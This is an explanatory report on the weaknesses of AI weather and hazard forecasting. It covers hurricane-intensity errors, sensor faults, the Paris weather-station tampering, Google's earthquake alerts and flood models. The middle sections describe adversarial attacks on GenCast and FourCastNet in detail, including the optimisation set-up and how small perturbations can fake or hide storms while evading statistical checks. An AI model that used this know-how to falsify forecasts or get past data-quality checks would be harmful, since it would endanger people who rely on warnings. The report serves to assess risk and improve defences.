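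Ordinary testing would not have caught this failure. The version trained without strong storms predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of Category 5 storms about as well as the other versions. It got only the strength of the Category 5 storms wrong, predicting believable but weaker storms.

The training data still contained very low pressures from big winter storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help, because such storms draw their energy from a different source and have a different structure. Hurricanes from another ocean did help. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms only from the western Pacific, the model still predicted many Category 5 storms there, and for 3 of the 13 it did about as well as the full version. So a storm that is new to one region is less of a problem than one stronger than any in the world's record. GraphCast also predicted the unprecedented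 2024 rainfall in Dubai well, perhaps because similar weather had occurred elsewhere, as Zhang and colleagues note.

The experiment also showed that FourCastNet had not learned one of the basic rules of a hurricane. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the inward pull of low pressure roughly balances the forces from the rotating wind:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where g is gravity, Z the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around the storm and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. ERA5's storms obey this balance. FourCastNet's did not within about 200 km of the centre, even in the version trained on everything.

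FourCastNet is an older model that makes one forecast at a time, and nobody has published the same experiment on WeatherNext 2 or GenCast. Chalumeau and colleagues found that both models reproduce the way wind and pressure vary together in ECMWF's analysis, once differences in overall strength are set aside. This is encouraging, but a looser test than the balance above.

### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

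The 2025 Atlantic season had three Category 5 hurricanes, one short of the record. According to Cangialosi and colleagues, Google's hurricane model led on track forecasts, matched the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storm strength at most lead times, and was the best model for strength. In the eastern Pacific, it beat the official track forecasts from two to five days ahead. It was also the best single model for strength there for the first two days, but physics-based models built specifically for hurricanes were better after that. Heise's *AI beats meteorologists* reports preliminary five-day track errors of about 165 nautical miles (305 km) for Google's model and 360 (670 km) for the main US physics-based model.

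Physics-based models can also be poor at forecasting a storm's strength. ECMWF's had little or no skill in either ocean. In the Atlantic, the human forecasters were better than any of the models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in a day.

These successes don't contradict the experiment with the missing storms, because ERA5 contains earlier Category 5 hurricanes and Google's model could learn from them. Not all AI forecasts of hurricane winds are this good. Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, and GenCast did so for 78%. But both models' peak winds were too weak, while the physics-based ensemble's were within 10% of ECMWF's analysis. Google had given both models extra training on that analysis, which has stronger storms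 than ERA5, yet the models' winds stayed close to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues took these winds from the models' weather grids, whereas the center scores the strength that Google forecasts for each storm. Someone using only the grids could therefore expect a weaker hurricane than someone using Google's storm forecasts.

ECMWF's AI model had a worse version of this problem. It predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but its forecasts of strength were less accurate than a simple estimate from past storms, Local 10 reports. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the strength error to a third of its previous size when applied to the 2025 storms. The correction covers only the single forecast, so the AI ensemble still underestimated the strength of hurricanes in the 2026 season.

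By 6 September 2026, the five-day track errors of Google's model were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecast across the Atlantic and Pacific. Google's model predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecast, but both were less accurate than HCCA, a blend of models that corrects each one's usual errors. These figures are provisional and come mostly from the Pacific. The Atlantic had only one hurricane all year, Isaias in October, while the eastern Pacific had ten, three of which reached Category 5, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). Google's results are also little guide to how well other AI models perform, as Lowry (2026) stresses in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*.

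Better training has helped most where there are many examples to learn from. For events with few or no examples, researchers have proposed adding simulated extremes from climate models to the training data, or building physical laws into the network. Both ideas are promising, but no one has yet shown that either solves the problem in daily forecasting.

### Sensor changes and missing data

Most AI weather models start from an analysis, so a bad sensor affects them only through data assimilation. If the thermometer in the earlier example, which has a weight of 0.8, drifts until it reads 2 °C too warm, the estimate becomes 1.6 °C too warm. In practice, many other observations dilute the error, and quality control rejects readings that are far from the short forecast. A slow drift is harder to catch because each reading is only slightly off.

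If the thermometer stops working, the estimate goes back to the short forecast of 20 °C instead of 22.4 °C. The AI model runs as usual because the grid doesn't mark the value as only a forecast.

Physics-based models inherit the same wrong temperature, but AI models are also tuned to the particular analysis they trained on. That is why ECMWF had to retrain its own AI models before the May 2026 upgrade. Wessel and colleagues found a related effect in a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5. It clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5, but came last when scored against ECMWF's operational analysis.

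In both examples the whole analysis changes, which is a much bigger shift than one faulty instrument would cause. Direct evidence about faulty sensors is scarce. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) tests a model by adding random errors to its starting data, and notes how little earlier research there is on imperfect input in hurricane forecasts. Random errors are also an easier test than a drifting satellite instrument, because they partly cancel out, while the drift pushes thousands of readings in the same direction.

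The risk is probably greater for the new models that read observations directly, such as WeatherNext 3 and ECMWF's prototype. These networks learn which weather goes with which readings from particular instruments. If a replacement satellite measures slightly different wavelengths, the same weather produces different readings, and the network may treat them as different weather until its developers adjust it. Conventional data assimilation calculates what each instrument should measure, so engineers can enter the new satellite's properties without waiting for a long record of its readings.

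### Which errors would a forecaster notice?

Forecasters notice errors that make a forecast unstable or put it in conflict with other information they have. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, Google's predicted track jumped from one run to the next, while the official forecast shifted steadily east. Google's track errors for the storm were smaller overall, but anyone comparing successive runs could see that a single run was unreliable. A complete breakdown is also easy to spot. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a few forecasts from models trained without strong storms reached very low pressures, but only because the simulation was about to break down.

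Forecasters can also correct for an error that is always in the same direction. They know that ECMWF's AI ensemble forecasts hurricanes as too weak, and for storms near the United States they often have aircraft measurements to compare with the forecasts. A small weather service with no aircraft and little experience of the model may not know how large a correction to make.

The dangerous errors are those that give no sign the forecast is wrong, such as predicting a Category 3 hurricane when a Category 5 is coming. If a heat warning triggers at 40 °C and the forecast is 38 °C, no warning goes out, even if the temperature then reaches 41 °C. An automatic check on the balance between wind and pressure would not have distinguished FourCastNet's bad forecasts from its good ones, because the good ones also violated that balance.

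The forecasts in an ensemble can also agree with each other and still be wrong, even when they come from a physics-based model. On 19 July 2022, London broke its July heat record. Both 36 and 12 hours earlier, every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was too cool, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial chance of temperatures close to what occurred.

A sensor's drift can go unnoticed even after the forecast period has passed. If the same faulty instrument feeds both the forecast and the analysis that meteorologists use to check it, the two will agree. To find the error, meteorologists have to compare both with measurements from other instruments, such as those on weather stations or balloons.

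## Could tampering with observations falsify an AI forecast?

In computer experiments, researchers have made AI weather models predict storms that never came, and miss ones that did, by slightly changing the data a forecast starts from. Nobody is known to have done this to a working forecast. It would be harder than in the experiments, because a real attacker can only alter measurements, and these pass through checks and data assimilation before they reach most AI models. But some people have reason to falsify weather data, and in April 2026 somebody apparently did so at an airport in Paris.

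### The Paris weather station

Météo-France, the French weather service, has an automatic station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. Until 19 April 2026, the betting site Polymarket used its readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. The reading jumped by 4 °C on the evening of 6 April and by 5 °C on the evening of 15 April, each time producing the day's high, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On the 15th, the temperature had peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and was falling when the reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes.

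Several bettors profited from this. One account, less than a month old, won nearly $14,000 by betting $735 that the temperature would reach 21 °C on 6 April, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. Another turned $500 into more than $3,000 by betting on 22 °C on 15 April. A trader who bet that the high that day would not be 18 °C made more than $21,000. Bettors wagered about $1.4 million across the two days, with each day's total more than double the usual amount. None of this proves that a winning bettor tampered with the station.

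Traders and independent meteorologists helped raise the alarm by questioning the readings on a French weather forum, and Ruben Hallali, who runs the Paris weather company HD Rain, reported them to Météo-France. His company certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically when the weather meets set conditions, so he was already watching the station closely. He told DL News that the jump was "absent from every neighbouring observation". Humidity also dropped abruptly on the 15th. Warming air lowers its relative humidity, so a heat source near the instruments seems more likely than someone editing the temperature in a computer file.

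How the suspected tampering was done is still unclear. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) mentions a hair dryer or a lighter as possible tools. The French gambling regulator, ANJ, wrote in July that somebody may have hacked the sensors. Météo-France's technicians examined the data and the station, and the service then filed a complaint about "tampering of an automated data processing system", according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim). The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026). The regulator also found that Polymarket did not check the identity of its French and European users, which makes it harder to connect a bet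 with a person.

Whoever did this needed to change only one number at one station and did not have to fool a forecasting model. There are no reports that the false readings affected a forecast, but Hallali warned that they could endanger aircraft because pilots and controllers use the station's data for take-offs and landings. The case shows that someone with a small financial motive can probably interfere with an official station at France's largest airport. People noticed because the change was large and confined to one place, and because those watching the readings had money at stake. An attacker would need to make tiny changes in a great many places to falsify a forecast without being noticed.

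### The attack on GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues, computer security researchers in Berlin, set out to find how tiny those changes could be. Their target was GenCast, which starts from two states of the atmosphere 12 hours apart and turns random noise into a prediction of the next one. They searched for the most effective change by solving this problem:

minimise A( f(X_t + δ_t, X_{t−1} + δ_{t−1}) ), where for every variable the average of δ is 0 and its standard deviation is at most ε

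X_t and X_{t−1} are the two starting grids, δ is the change the attacker adds to each, and f is the forecast that results. A measures how far this forecast is from the one the attacker wants, such as a gale over London. ε limits the size of the change.

The search resembles training, except that software keeps the network fixed and adjusts the weather data to make the forecast wrong in a chosen way. Software can differentiate the simple operations that make up a neural network, so it can calculate, for each of the more than five million input values, whether a slight increase would move the forecast toward the false one. This is harder with GenCast because each prediction takes 40 steps and random noise changes the result every time. The researchers therefore used a shortened version of the process to find changes that work regardless of the noise.

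To set the limit on the attack, the researchers imagined an attacker who controls one satellite in polar orbit, which passes over the whole Earth about every 12 hours and so could affect any part of the grid. ECMWF uses data from about 100 satellites, so they estimated that an average one accounts for roughly 1% of the total observation error. They then chose a stricter limit, under which the attack could increase the noise by no more than 0.25% of the typical error of a short forecast. Their abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but in the experiment the percentage refers to the amount of added noise, which the attacker can spread over the entire globe.

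The researchers drew 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, including Leipzig, Suez and Los Angeles, and picked a random time in 2022 for each. They then altered the data from two days earlier to try to make the forecast show extreme wind, heat or rain there. The table gives averages across all 100 places.

| False forecast | Added noise needed for an extreme | Change in the forecast at the 0.25% limit | Chance of detection by a statistical test |
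|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | about 0.08% | +30.7 metres per second (111 km/h) | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain over 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm | 0.20% |

The added wind alone comes close to hurricane force, which begins at 119 km/h. The attack needed somewhat more noise far from the equator but still stayed within the limit. Two older methods, one designed for image generators and the other for robots, could not produce extreme wind or rain within that limit. The result therefore depends on how good the search is, and a better search might need even less noise.

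Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide real disasters by altering the data two and a half days before the peak of each. Cyclone Amphan brought heavy rain to Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020. GenCast predicted this correctly from the original data, but it predicted no rain in the target area when given the altered data. The false forecast showed the storm dropping its rain over the sea and weakening before it reached land, which a forecaster could easily have believed.

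The attack on the forecast of the 2006 European heatwave was cruder. It targeted only the eastern part of the heatwave, but the heat disappeared from neighbouring areas too, and the forecast showed 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which people there would have found odd. The researchers say an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a particular temperature instead of the lowest possible one. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they lowered the predicted wind where the storm came ashore, near New Orleans, and raised it elsewhere, which moved the predicted track to the new location. These three cases were selected, so they show that an attacker could hide a disaster from GenCast but not how often such an attack would work.

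The last column of the table comes from a test that favours the defender. Any random noise the attacker adds slightly raises the variance of the grid's errors, from its normal value of σ_b² to σ_b² + ε². The researchers calculated how often a standard test would detect this increase, assuming that the defender knows σ_b² exactly and that it never changes, neither of which is true in practice. The test would have detected the two older methods more than 95% of the time in all but one case, and the researchers' own method about 3% of the time or less.

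The researchers' test measured only the total amount of noise, which is too little to support their conclusion that statistical detection is not a viable defence. The attack did not keep wind, pressure and temperature physically consistent with each other, and the researchers accept that checking for inconsistencies might work better. But measurement errors also upset these balances in genuine data, and extreme weather is unusual by definition, so a check that is too strict will reject real storms.

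### From the grid to a real satellite

The experiment gave the attacker several advantages that a real attacker might lack. One was a copy of the model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. This is realistic for many systems, because weather researchers generally publish their models. Without the weights, an attacker would have to experiment on the live system, which Imgrund and colleagues consider impractical. Even 1,000 attempts would take 500 days if the system makes one forecast every 12 hours. The attacker could instead train an imitation on the model's published forecasts, but that would also be slow, and an attack designed on the imitation would still have to work on the real model.

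A larger gap is that the researchers altered the finished grid, whereas someone who controls a satellite can alter only its measurements. The attacker would have to work backwards through data assimilation to find measurements that produce the right change in the grid, and such measurements may not exist. The researchers' attack adjusts every variable at every height, while a satellite's measurements reveal only some of them. Data assimilation also spreads the influence of each reading smoothly over the surrounding area, which could blur the pattern the attack needs.

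The researchers reply that their limit on noise already reflects how little one satellite can do, but that limit restricts only the size of the change, not its pattern. They also argue that the difficulty for attackers will disappear as AI takes over data assimilation, because attackers will then be able to calculate directly which measurements to change. This argument is about future systems, though some already run as prototypes. Nobody has shown the whole attack working on an operational system, from a satellite's measurements to a false forecast.

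An attacker also has to send false data before the analysis exists, and so has to guess what it will contain. Imgrund and colleagues suggest using a forecast made from earlier data, but a pattern designed for a slightly different atmosphere may work less well. The attacker then has to repeat the attack, because weather services replace their forecasts several times a day. If one run hides a hurricane and the next shows it again, forecasters will probably investigate. The researchers argue that repetition could help the attacker, because data assimilation carries traces of old observations forward, so smaller changes could build up over several days. They did not test this. Repetition also gives the defender more chances to detect the attack. If a test catches 3% of attempts and its results are independent, it has about an 11% chance of catching at least one of four.

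The experiment used a coarse grid, with points one degree apart, and an ensemble of only five forecasts. An operational system has a finer grid and often about 50 forecasts. An attacker would have more values to alter but also more forecasts to mislead, so the attack could be easier or harder.

Ordinary forecast errors would grow only about fourfold in two days, whereas in this attack a small fraction of the usual error changed the forecast by almost 25 °C. An attacker can choose errors that grow faster than random ones, but this much growth probably comes from the network and not from the atmosphere. A physics-based model that started from the same altered grid might therefore predict something much closer to the truth, which is one reason to compare the two types of model.

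Imgrund and colleagues recommended delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models unless the data sources can be fully trusted. But ECMWF's AI ensemble and NOAA's three AI-based systems all went into operation after the first version of the paper appeared in April 2025.

### Later experiments and the report for ECMWF

Other researchers have since made false forecasts in different ways, but they have not shown that tampering with instruments could produce the necessary changes in the gridded data. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, again with full access to the model. They altered the starting data so that the model's forecast for the next day resembled the weather five days ahead. This worked well when they put no limit on the changes, but they acknowledge that a meteorologist could readily spot such an attack.

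The researchers then changed only the temperature near the ground, and the false forecast was about as convincing as before. When they changed the temperature only over part of South America, they could disturb the forecast there but not make it match their target. They suspect that the model dilutes local changes by mixing them with the surrounding weather. This suggests that tampering with stations in one country may not be enough to fake a heatwave. The changes also left visible patches on the map until the researchers added a penalty for abrupt edges.

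Arif and colleagues describe their changes as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. In total size, the temperature-only change was 57% of the noise and the South American one about 11%. But the noise covered all 20 of the model's variables everywhere on Earth, and the attacks changed only one of them. At the points it altered, the temperature-only change was on average about 2.5 times as large as the noise, and the South American one about twice as large. A total can be small because the attack leaves most of the data unchanged, so a small total is weak evidence that nobody would notice the part that was changed.

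*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to make local attacks harder to see. The method separates the weather data into broad and fine patterns in space and time, and controls how much it changes each. The altered data stayed close to the original while the models' forecasts moved towards the one the attacker chose, and the method did better than existing ones on various measures.

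Separate software usually produces hurricane tracks by finding the storm in the weather model's output and following it from one time step to the next. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) describes a way to alter a forecast so that this software reports a false track, without the zigzags that might reveal the tampering. The attack changes the forecast after the model has made it, so someone who breaks into a computer that stores or distributes forecasts could use it. It does not show whether false observations could produce the same result.

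*Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* offers a view closer to operational forecasting. The technology company Eviden wrote the report for an EU programme and ECMWF published it, with an ECMWF scientist who works on AIFS among the reviewers. In the report, dated two months before the Paris readings, Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) found no case of such an attack outside theoretical work. They expect that one would require considerable expertise and sustained effort. They worry less about corrupted training data than about false data at the moment of forecasting, because the training dataset ERA5 is so widely used and well documented that changes to it would be easy to find. They also warn of financial motives, since false forecasts could move energy and commodity prices.

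Mahendran and colleagues consider the same kind of attack on a physics-based model infeasible because of the time and resources it would take. This may be overstated. For decades ECMWF has built its physics-based ensembles partly by calculating which small changes to the starting data grow fastest, which is a related problem. But that calculation requires a supercomputer and specialised software, whereas Imgrund and colleagues ran their attack on a single server with four graphics processors. AI has greatly reduced the computing power needed for the attack, even if the attack was already possible without it.

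### How ECMWF checks observations

Before using an observation, ECMWF compares it with its latest short forecast. For a thermometer this is a simple subtraction. For a satellite, software first calculates how much radiation the instrument should have recorded if the short forecast were correct. If the gap between the two is too large, the system rejects the observation or gives it less weight. In simplified form, it rejects a reading y when

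|y − x_b| > k × √(σ_b² + σ_o²)

where x_b is the value from the short forecast, σ_b and σ_o are the typical errors of the forecast and the instrument, and k sets how strict the check is.

In the earlier thermometer example, these errors were 2 °C and 1 °C, so a typical gap is √5, or about 2.2 °C. With k = 3, the system would reject any reading more than 6.7 °C from the short forecast. A false jump of 5 °C, as in Paris, would pass if the short forecast matched the real temperature. A more accurate forecast would lower the limit. If its typical error were 1 °C instead of 2 °C, the limit would be 4.2 °C and the system would reject the same reading.

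Other checks compare a reading with those from nearby places and with earlier readings from the same instrument. A jump at a single station should fail these checks. ECMWF also tracks how much each instrument's readings differ from the short forecast over time. If a satellite channel that used to agree with the forecast starts to differ from it by half a degree on average, staff can investigate or stop using the channel. The system also estimates the usual bias of many satellite instruments and subtracts it, which would cancel part of a constant false offset.

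Together these checks are good at catching ordinary faults, such as a frozen thermometer, a ship that reports the wrong position or a satellite channel that suddenly fails. They work less well in real extremes. When a storm is much stronger than the short forecast predicted, the true readings look like errors, and a strict limit would reject the most valuable data. A weather service therefore has to accept some readings that differ widely from the forecast, and an attacker can use that tolerance to get false ones accepted.

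Small coordinated changes can be harder to detect because each altered reading looks normal on its own. Suppose 10,000 thermometers like the one above have independent errors, and an attacker alters each reading by 0.1 °C. Every reading that would have passed the first check will almost certainly still pass. If the attacker raises all of them, the average gap grows by 0.1 °C, more than four times its typical chance variation, and the long-term statistics would reveal the change. If the attacker raises half and lowers the other half, the average gap stays the same. The variance of the gaps rises by 0.2%, but it typically varies by about 1.4% by chance alone. The pattern of raised and lowered readings misleads the forecast, and neither the average nor the variance measures that pattern.

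In the attack on GenCast, the added noise had to average zero for each variable, so a defender would have to look for the pattern of the noise to find it. The defender could leave out one satellite, repeat the data assimilation and see whether the predicted storm disappears, but doing this for every satellite several times a day would take a great deal of computing.

Mahendran and colleagues recommend further automatic checks, including tests for shifts in the distribution of the data and for values that are physically implausible next to their neighbours. They accept that a clever attack might evade these checks, but argue that each one leaves the attacker fewer options. Using several models could also limit the attacker, if no single small change misleads all of them. They are more cautious about training models on examples of attacks, which has helped in image recognition. A sticker on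 a road sign should never change the sign's meaning, but a small change in the atmosphere sometimes determines whether a storm forms, so a model trained to ignore small changes could miss some storms.

Ordinary computer security may achieve more than any of this, because it can stop false data from getting in. ECMWF divides its network into zones with separate controls, and Mahendran and colleagues call for encrypted processing of satellite data. Arif and colleagues recount that hackers broke into four NOAA websites in September 2014, which made satellite images temporarily unavailable. The attack did not falsify data, but it reached systems connected with satellite imagery.

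Encryption also has limits. It can show that nobody changed a measurement after it left the instrument, but it can't reveal that someone warmed the thermometer, because the false reading is transmitted unaltered. Nor does it protect against a country that falsifies data from its own satellite, which Imgrund and colleagues and the ECMWF report both discuss as a serious possibility. A weather service could refuse data from countries it distrusts, but that would make its daily forecasts less accurate to guard against an attack that may never happen.

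### AI-DOP and forecasts made directly from observations

ECMWF's prototype AI-DOP (direct observation prediction) has a similar design to AIFS but forecasts directly from observations, without needing an analysis. An attacker with a copy of the network could therefore calculate how each satellite reading affects the forecast without working backwards through a separate data assimilation system, which is the biggest obstacle to carrying out the published attacks. None of the attack experiments described above tested this, so it is unknown how vulnerable AI-DOP is.

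AI-DOP also loses the protection that data assimilation provides by weighting each reading. It learns during training how much weight to give each instrument, so if a satellite was reliable throughout that period, the network has no basis for discounting its readings.

A system that skips data assimilation can still have its observations checked. AI-DOP shares the IFS's observation processing, so ECMWF can compare AI-DOP's input with the IFS short forecast and remove suspicious readings before AI-DOP receives them. This check adds little work while the IFS is running anyway, but a weather service that adopted direct forecasting to do without a physics-based model would need another way to screen its observations.

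Each AI-DOP forecast includes expected values for many of the instrument readings that will arrive over the next few hours, so ECMWF could also flag readings that differ too much from those values, as it now does with the IFS. This would catch a broken sensor or a jump like the one in Paris. It would work less well against an attacker who has a copy of AI-DOP and can calculate in advance which readings will pass. A check based on the IFS would be harder to evade, because the attacker would have to satisfy two very different models at once.

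Direct forecasting might limit the damage in one respect. In a conventional system, the effects of false data can linger in successive short forecasts after the attack has stopped. If a direct model starts afresh from recent observations each time, the false data stop affecting its forecasts once they are too old to be included. The attacker would then have to keep falsifying data to keep the forecasts wrong.

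A suspicious forecast should also be easier to trace to its source with AI-DOP than with AIFS. With AIFS, an analyst can see which values in the starting grid most influenced a forecast, but each value is already a blend of many measurements. Mahendran and colleagues note that with AI-DOP, the same methods lead directly to particular observations. If a predicted hurricane depended almost entirely on one satellite, forecasters could check that satellite before issuing a warning. However, these methods take a lot of computation on large models, and small changes in the data can completely alter the explanation even when the forecast stays the same. An attacker could also use the methods to choose which satellite to tamper with.

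## How do AI flood, fire and earthquake systems fail in a disaster?

Automated warning and mapping systems tend to be least reliable in the largest disasters, because developers have few comparable events to learn from and because the disaster can cut the power and networks the systems need. Google's phone alerts badly underestimated the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, and AI flood models often miss the rarest floods. Damage maps made from satellite images can miss a wrecked building if its roof is intact. There is much less evidence about AI wildfire detection.

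### Google's earthquake alerts in Türkiye

An earthquake sends out fast P-waves, which usually do little damage, followed by slower, more destructive S-waves. An Android phone lying still can detect the P-wave with its accelerometer, a motion sensor. The phone sends a signal and its rough location to Google, where software compares signals from many phones, estimates the earthquake's position and magnitude, and alerts people the S-wave has not yet reached. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes two levels of alert. BeAware is for light shaking, while TakeAction, for stronger shaking, fills the screen and plays a loud sound.

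Google's Android earthquake alert system greatly underestimated the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck south-eastern Türkiye at 04:17 on 6 February 2023. That earthquake and a second one later that day killed more than 55,000 people. The system detected the first earthquake but estimated its magnitude at 4.5 after 7.1 seconds and never went above 4.9, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. Each step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so even the highest estimate implied less than 1/20,000 of the energy the earthquake released.

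Google therefore sent only 469 TakeAction alerts, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Another half a million people got the BeAware alert, which does not override Do Not Disturb and would not have woken many of them. Google's estimate for the second earthquake, which was magnitude 7.5, reached 6.3, and it sent 8,158 TakeAction alerts and just under four million BeAware alerts.

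One cause was that Google's algorithm stopped updating its estimate of the earthquake's size after 10 seconds. In a large earthquake, the break spreads along the fault for many seconds, so the first waves may reveal little about its final size. Noisy phones that triggered late made the estimate worse. The BeAware alert also made phones vibrate, which disturbed the sensors measuring the earthquake.

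Google's researchers later extended the 10 seconds to 30, became more selective about which phones to use, and removed the vibration. They published the results in *Science* in July 2025. When they ran the new algorithm on the first earthquake, the magnitude estimate started at 4.6 after 6.3 seconds and reached 7.4 after 24 seconds. The system would have sent 10 million TakeAction alerts, with up to 35 seconds of warning, and 67 million BeAware alerts.

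This shows that the phones had recorded enough to support a much better warning. It is weaker evidence that the corrections would work in the next large earthquake, because the researchers tested them on the same earthquake that had exposed the faults. S-waves travel at roughly 3.5 km per second, so they would have covered about 80 km during the 24-second delay. Anyone closer to the epicentre than that would have needed an alert based on an earlier, lower estimate.

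Results from other systems suggest that Google could have avoided such a large error. In simulations described in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, EPIC, a system that uses seismometers, gave early estimates of about magnitude 7 for both earthquakes, which is also too low but high enough to warn large areas. A smaller phone network, which people join by installing an app, gave up to 58 seconds of warning before strong shaking in the first earthquake, according to *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*.

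Stogaitis, a Google engineer, reports that the median error of the system's first magnitude estimate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25. But most of the earthquakes included in that median were much smaller than the one in Türkiye, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the system is for the largest earthquakes.

Google's earthquake alert system faced a harder test in Venezuela on 24 June 2026, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck about 40 seconds apart. Google alerted about 11.4 million users, according to The Yeshiva World's *How Google's Android Earthquake Alert System Warned Millions Before Venezuela's Deadly Quake* (2026). In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), Mostafa Mousavi, who works on the system for Google, describes videos in which the alert sounds 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking. The videos show that many people got a useful warning, but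 not how many got none. Screenshots in The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026) show an estimated magnitude of 6.2. Early estimates are often low, and this one was high enough to trigger alerts about 340 km away, but it was a full magnitude below the smaller earthquake.

Venezuela has no national earthquake warning system, so its people depend on Google's and cannot easily judge how well it works. After the earthquakes in Türkiye, Google first told the BBC the system had "performed well". BBC reporters spent months looking for someone who had received a TakeAction alert before the first earthquake and found nobody. Google says the system is meant to supplement national ones, but Harold Tobin, who directs a seismic network in the US Pacific Northwest, worries that some governments may decide they no longer need their own.

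### Floods on rivers without gauges

An AI flood model learns from rivers with gauges, which record how much water flows past. Developers pair each river's records with the weather over the land that drains into it and with that land's fixed features, such as slope, soil and area. The model learns, for example, that heavy rain on steep, wet ground raises a river quickly. For a river without a gauge, it predicts the flow from the local weather and the same kinds of features, on the assumption that similar rivers behave alike.

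Without a gauge nobody can check the forecast, so researchers test the method by leaving some places out of the training data. A common score is

score = 1 − Σ(observed − forecast)² / Σ(observed − average)²

*Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) divided central Europe into quarters and predicted river flow in each one with a model trained on the other three. The model was inaccurate until it included a component that simulates water flowing downstream from one grid square to the next. Scores then became positive for five of the six size classes of river, on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is as accurate as always guessing the river's average flow. The paper compared its predictions with flows reconstructed by another model, so errors at real gauges could be larger.

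Rare floods are hard to predict even on rivers a model was trained on. In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) tested an ECMWF flood model at 2,003 gauges from 2021 to 2024, using one-day-ahead weather forecasts. A 20-year flood has a 5% chance of happening in any year.

| Size of flood | Floods predicted on the right day | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-year | 50% | 58% |
| 5-year | 35% | 63% |
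| 10-year | 25% | 71% |
| 20-year | 0% | 88% |

The zero is probably the result for a typical river rather than for every river, since 12% of the 20-year alarms were correct. The test was strict, because a flood predicted one day late counted as both a miss and a false alarm. ECMWF's forecasters would judge each forecast against the model's own history instead of the gauge's. That reduces false alarms to 16% or less, but the model then predicts only 14% of 5-year floods and none of the 10-year ones.

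Taccari and colleagues trained ECMWF's flood model to minimise squared error, which smooths out flood peaks as it does hurricane winds. Google's model, which predicts a range of possible flows and uses more sources of rainfall data, was somewhat more accurate at the 1,218 gauges where the researchers compared the two. But it also did badly at 44 of the 125 gauges where ECMWF's model did very badly. A newer model, *Hapi* (2026), loses less of its skill as floods get rarer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its three-day forecasts scored 0.93 for 1.5-year floods and 0.72 for 100-year floods.

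A flood forecast also inherits errors in the rain forecast. ECMWF's flood model typically did worse than guessing the average flow when it used weather forecasts more than five days ahead. It gave a clear signal of a January 2024 flood in Belgium six days in advance, but its 27 December forecast missed the flood because the weather model had predicted little rain. Once the river had peaked, the flood model overestimated the next day's flow by about a third.

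Rainfall data alone can't show how much water will flow below a dam, because the dam's operators decide when to release it. The ECMWF model receives a measure of how heavily people regulate each river, but it averages conditions over the whole area upstream and does not represent individual dams. Taccari and colleagues list this as a limitation of such models but do not measure forecast skill separately for dammed rivers. A town below a dam therefore needs the operator's release plans as well as the AI forecast.

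Flash floods can start within hours of heavy rain and far from any gauge. Google trained its urban flash flood model on records of 2.6 million past floods drawn from news reports. In manual checks, 60% of the records had exactly the right place and time, and 82% were accurate enough to use, according to heise online's *Groundsource*. The model gives the probability of a flash flood in the next 24 hours for each 20 by 20 km square. One square can contain most of a city, so people cannot use the forecast to decide which streets to leave.

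*Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) reports that Google's model does about as well in much of South America and South-East Asia as in the richest countries. For comparison, the paper converts official US warnings to the model's grid squares. The converted warnings caught 22% of major floods, and 44% of the warnings matched a reported flood. The conversion puts the US warnings at a disadvantage, because forecasters issue them for smaller areas and shorter periods. The true share of correct warnings is also higher than 44%, since journalists don't report every flood. Missing reports make accuracy hard to measure in much of Africa too. Google's model leaves out areas with fewer than 100 people per square kilometre.

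### Damage maps in an unfamiliar city

AI damage maps come from a classifier, a model trained to grade building damage using hand-labelled examples from earlier disasters. A new city may have different roofs, denser streets or taller buildings, and its satellite images may be less detailed or taken from another angle. Mestre Carrillo, Castro-Rebolledo and Lozano (2026) note in *Territorial deprivation and remotely mapped building damage after the 2026 Colombia earthquake* that emergency mapping still relies heavily on experts examining images by eye, partly because models transfer poorly from one disaster or region to another.

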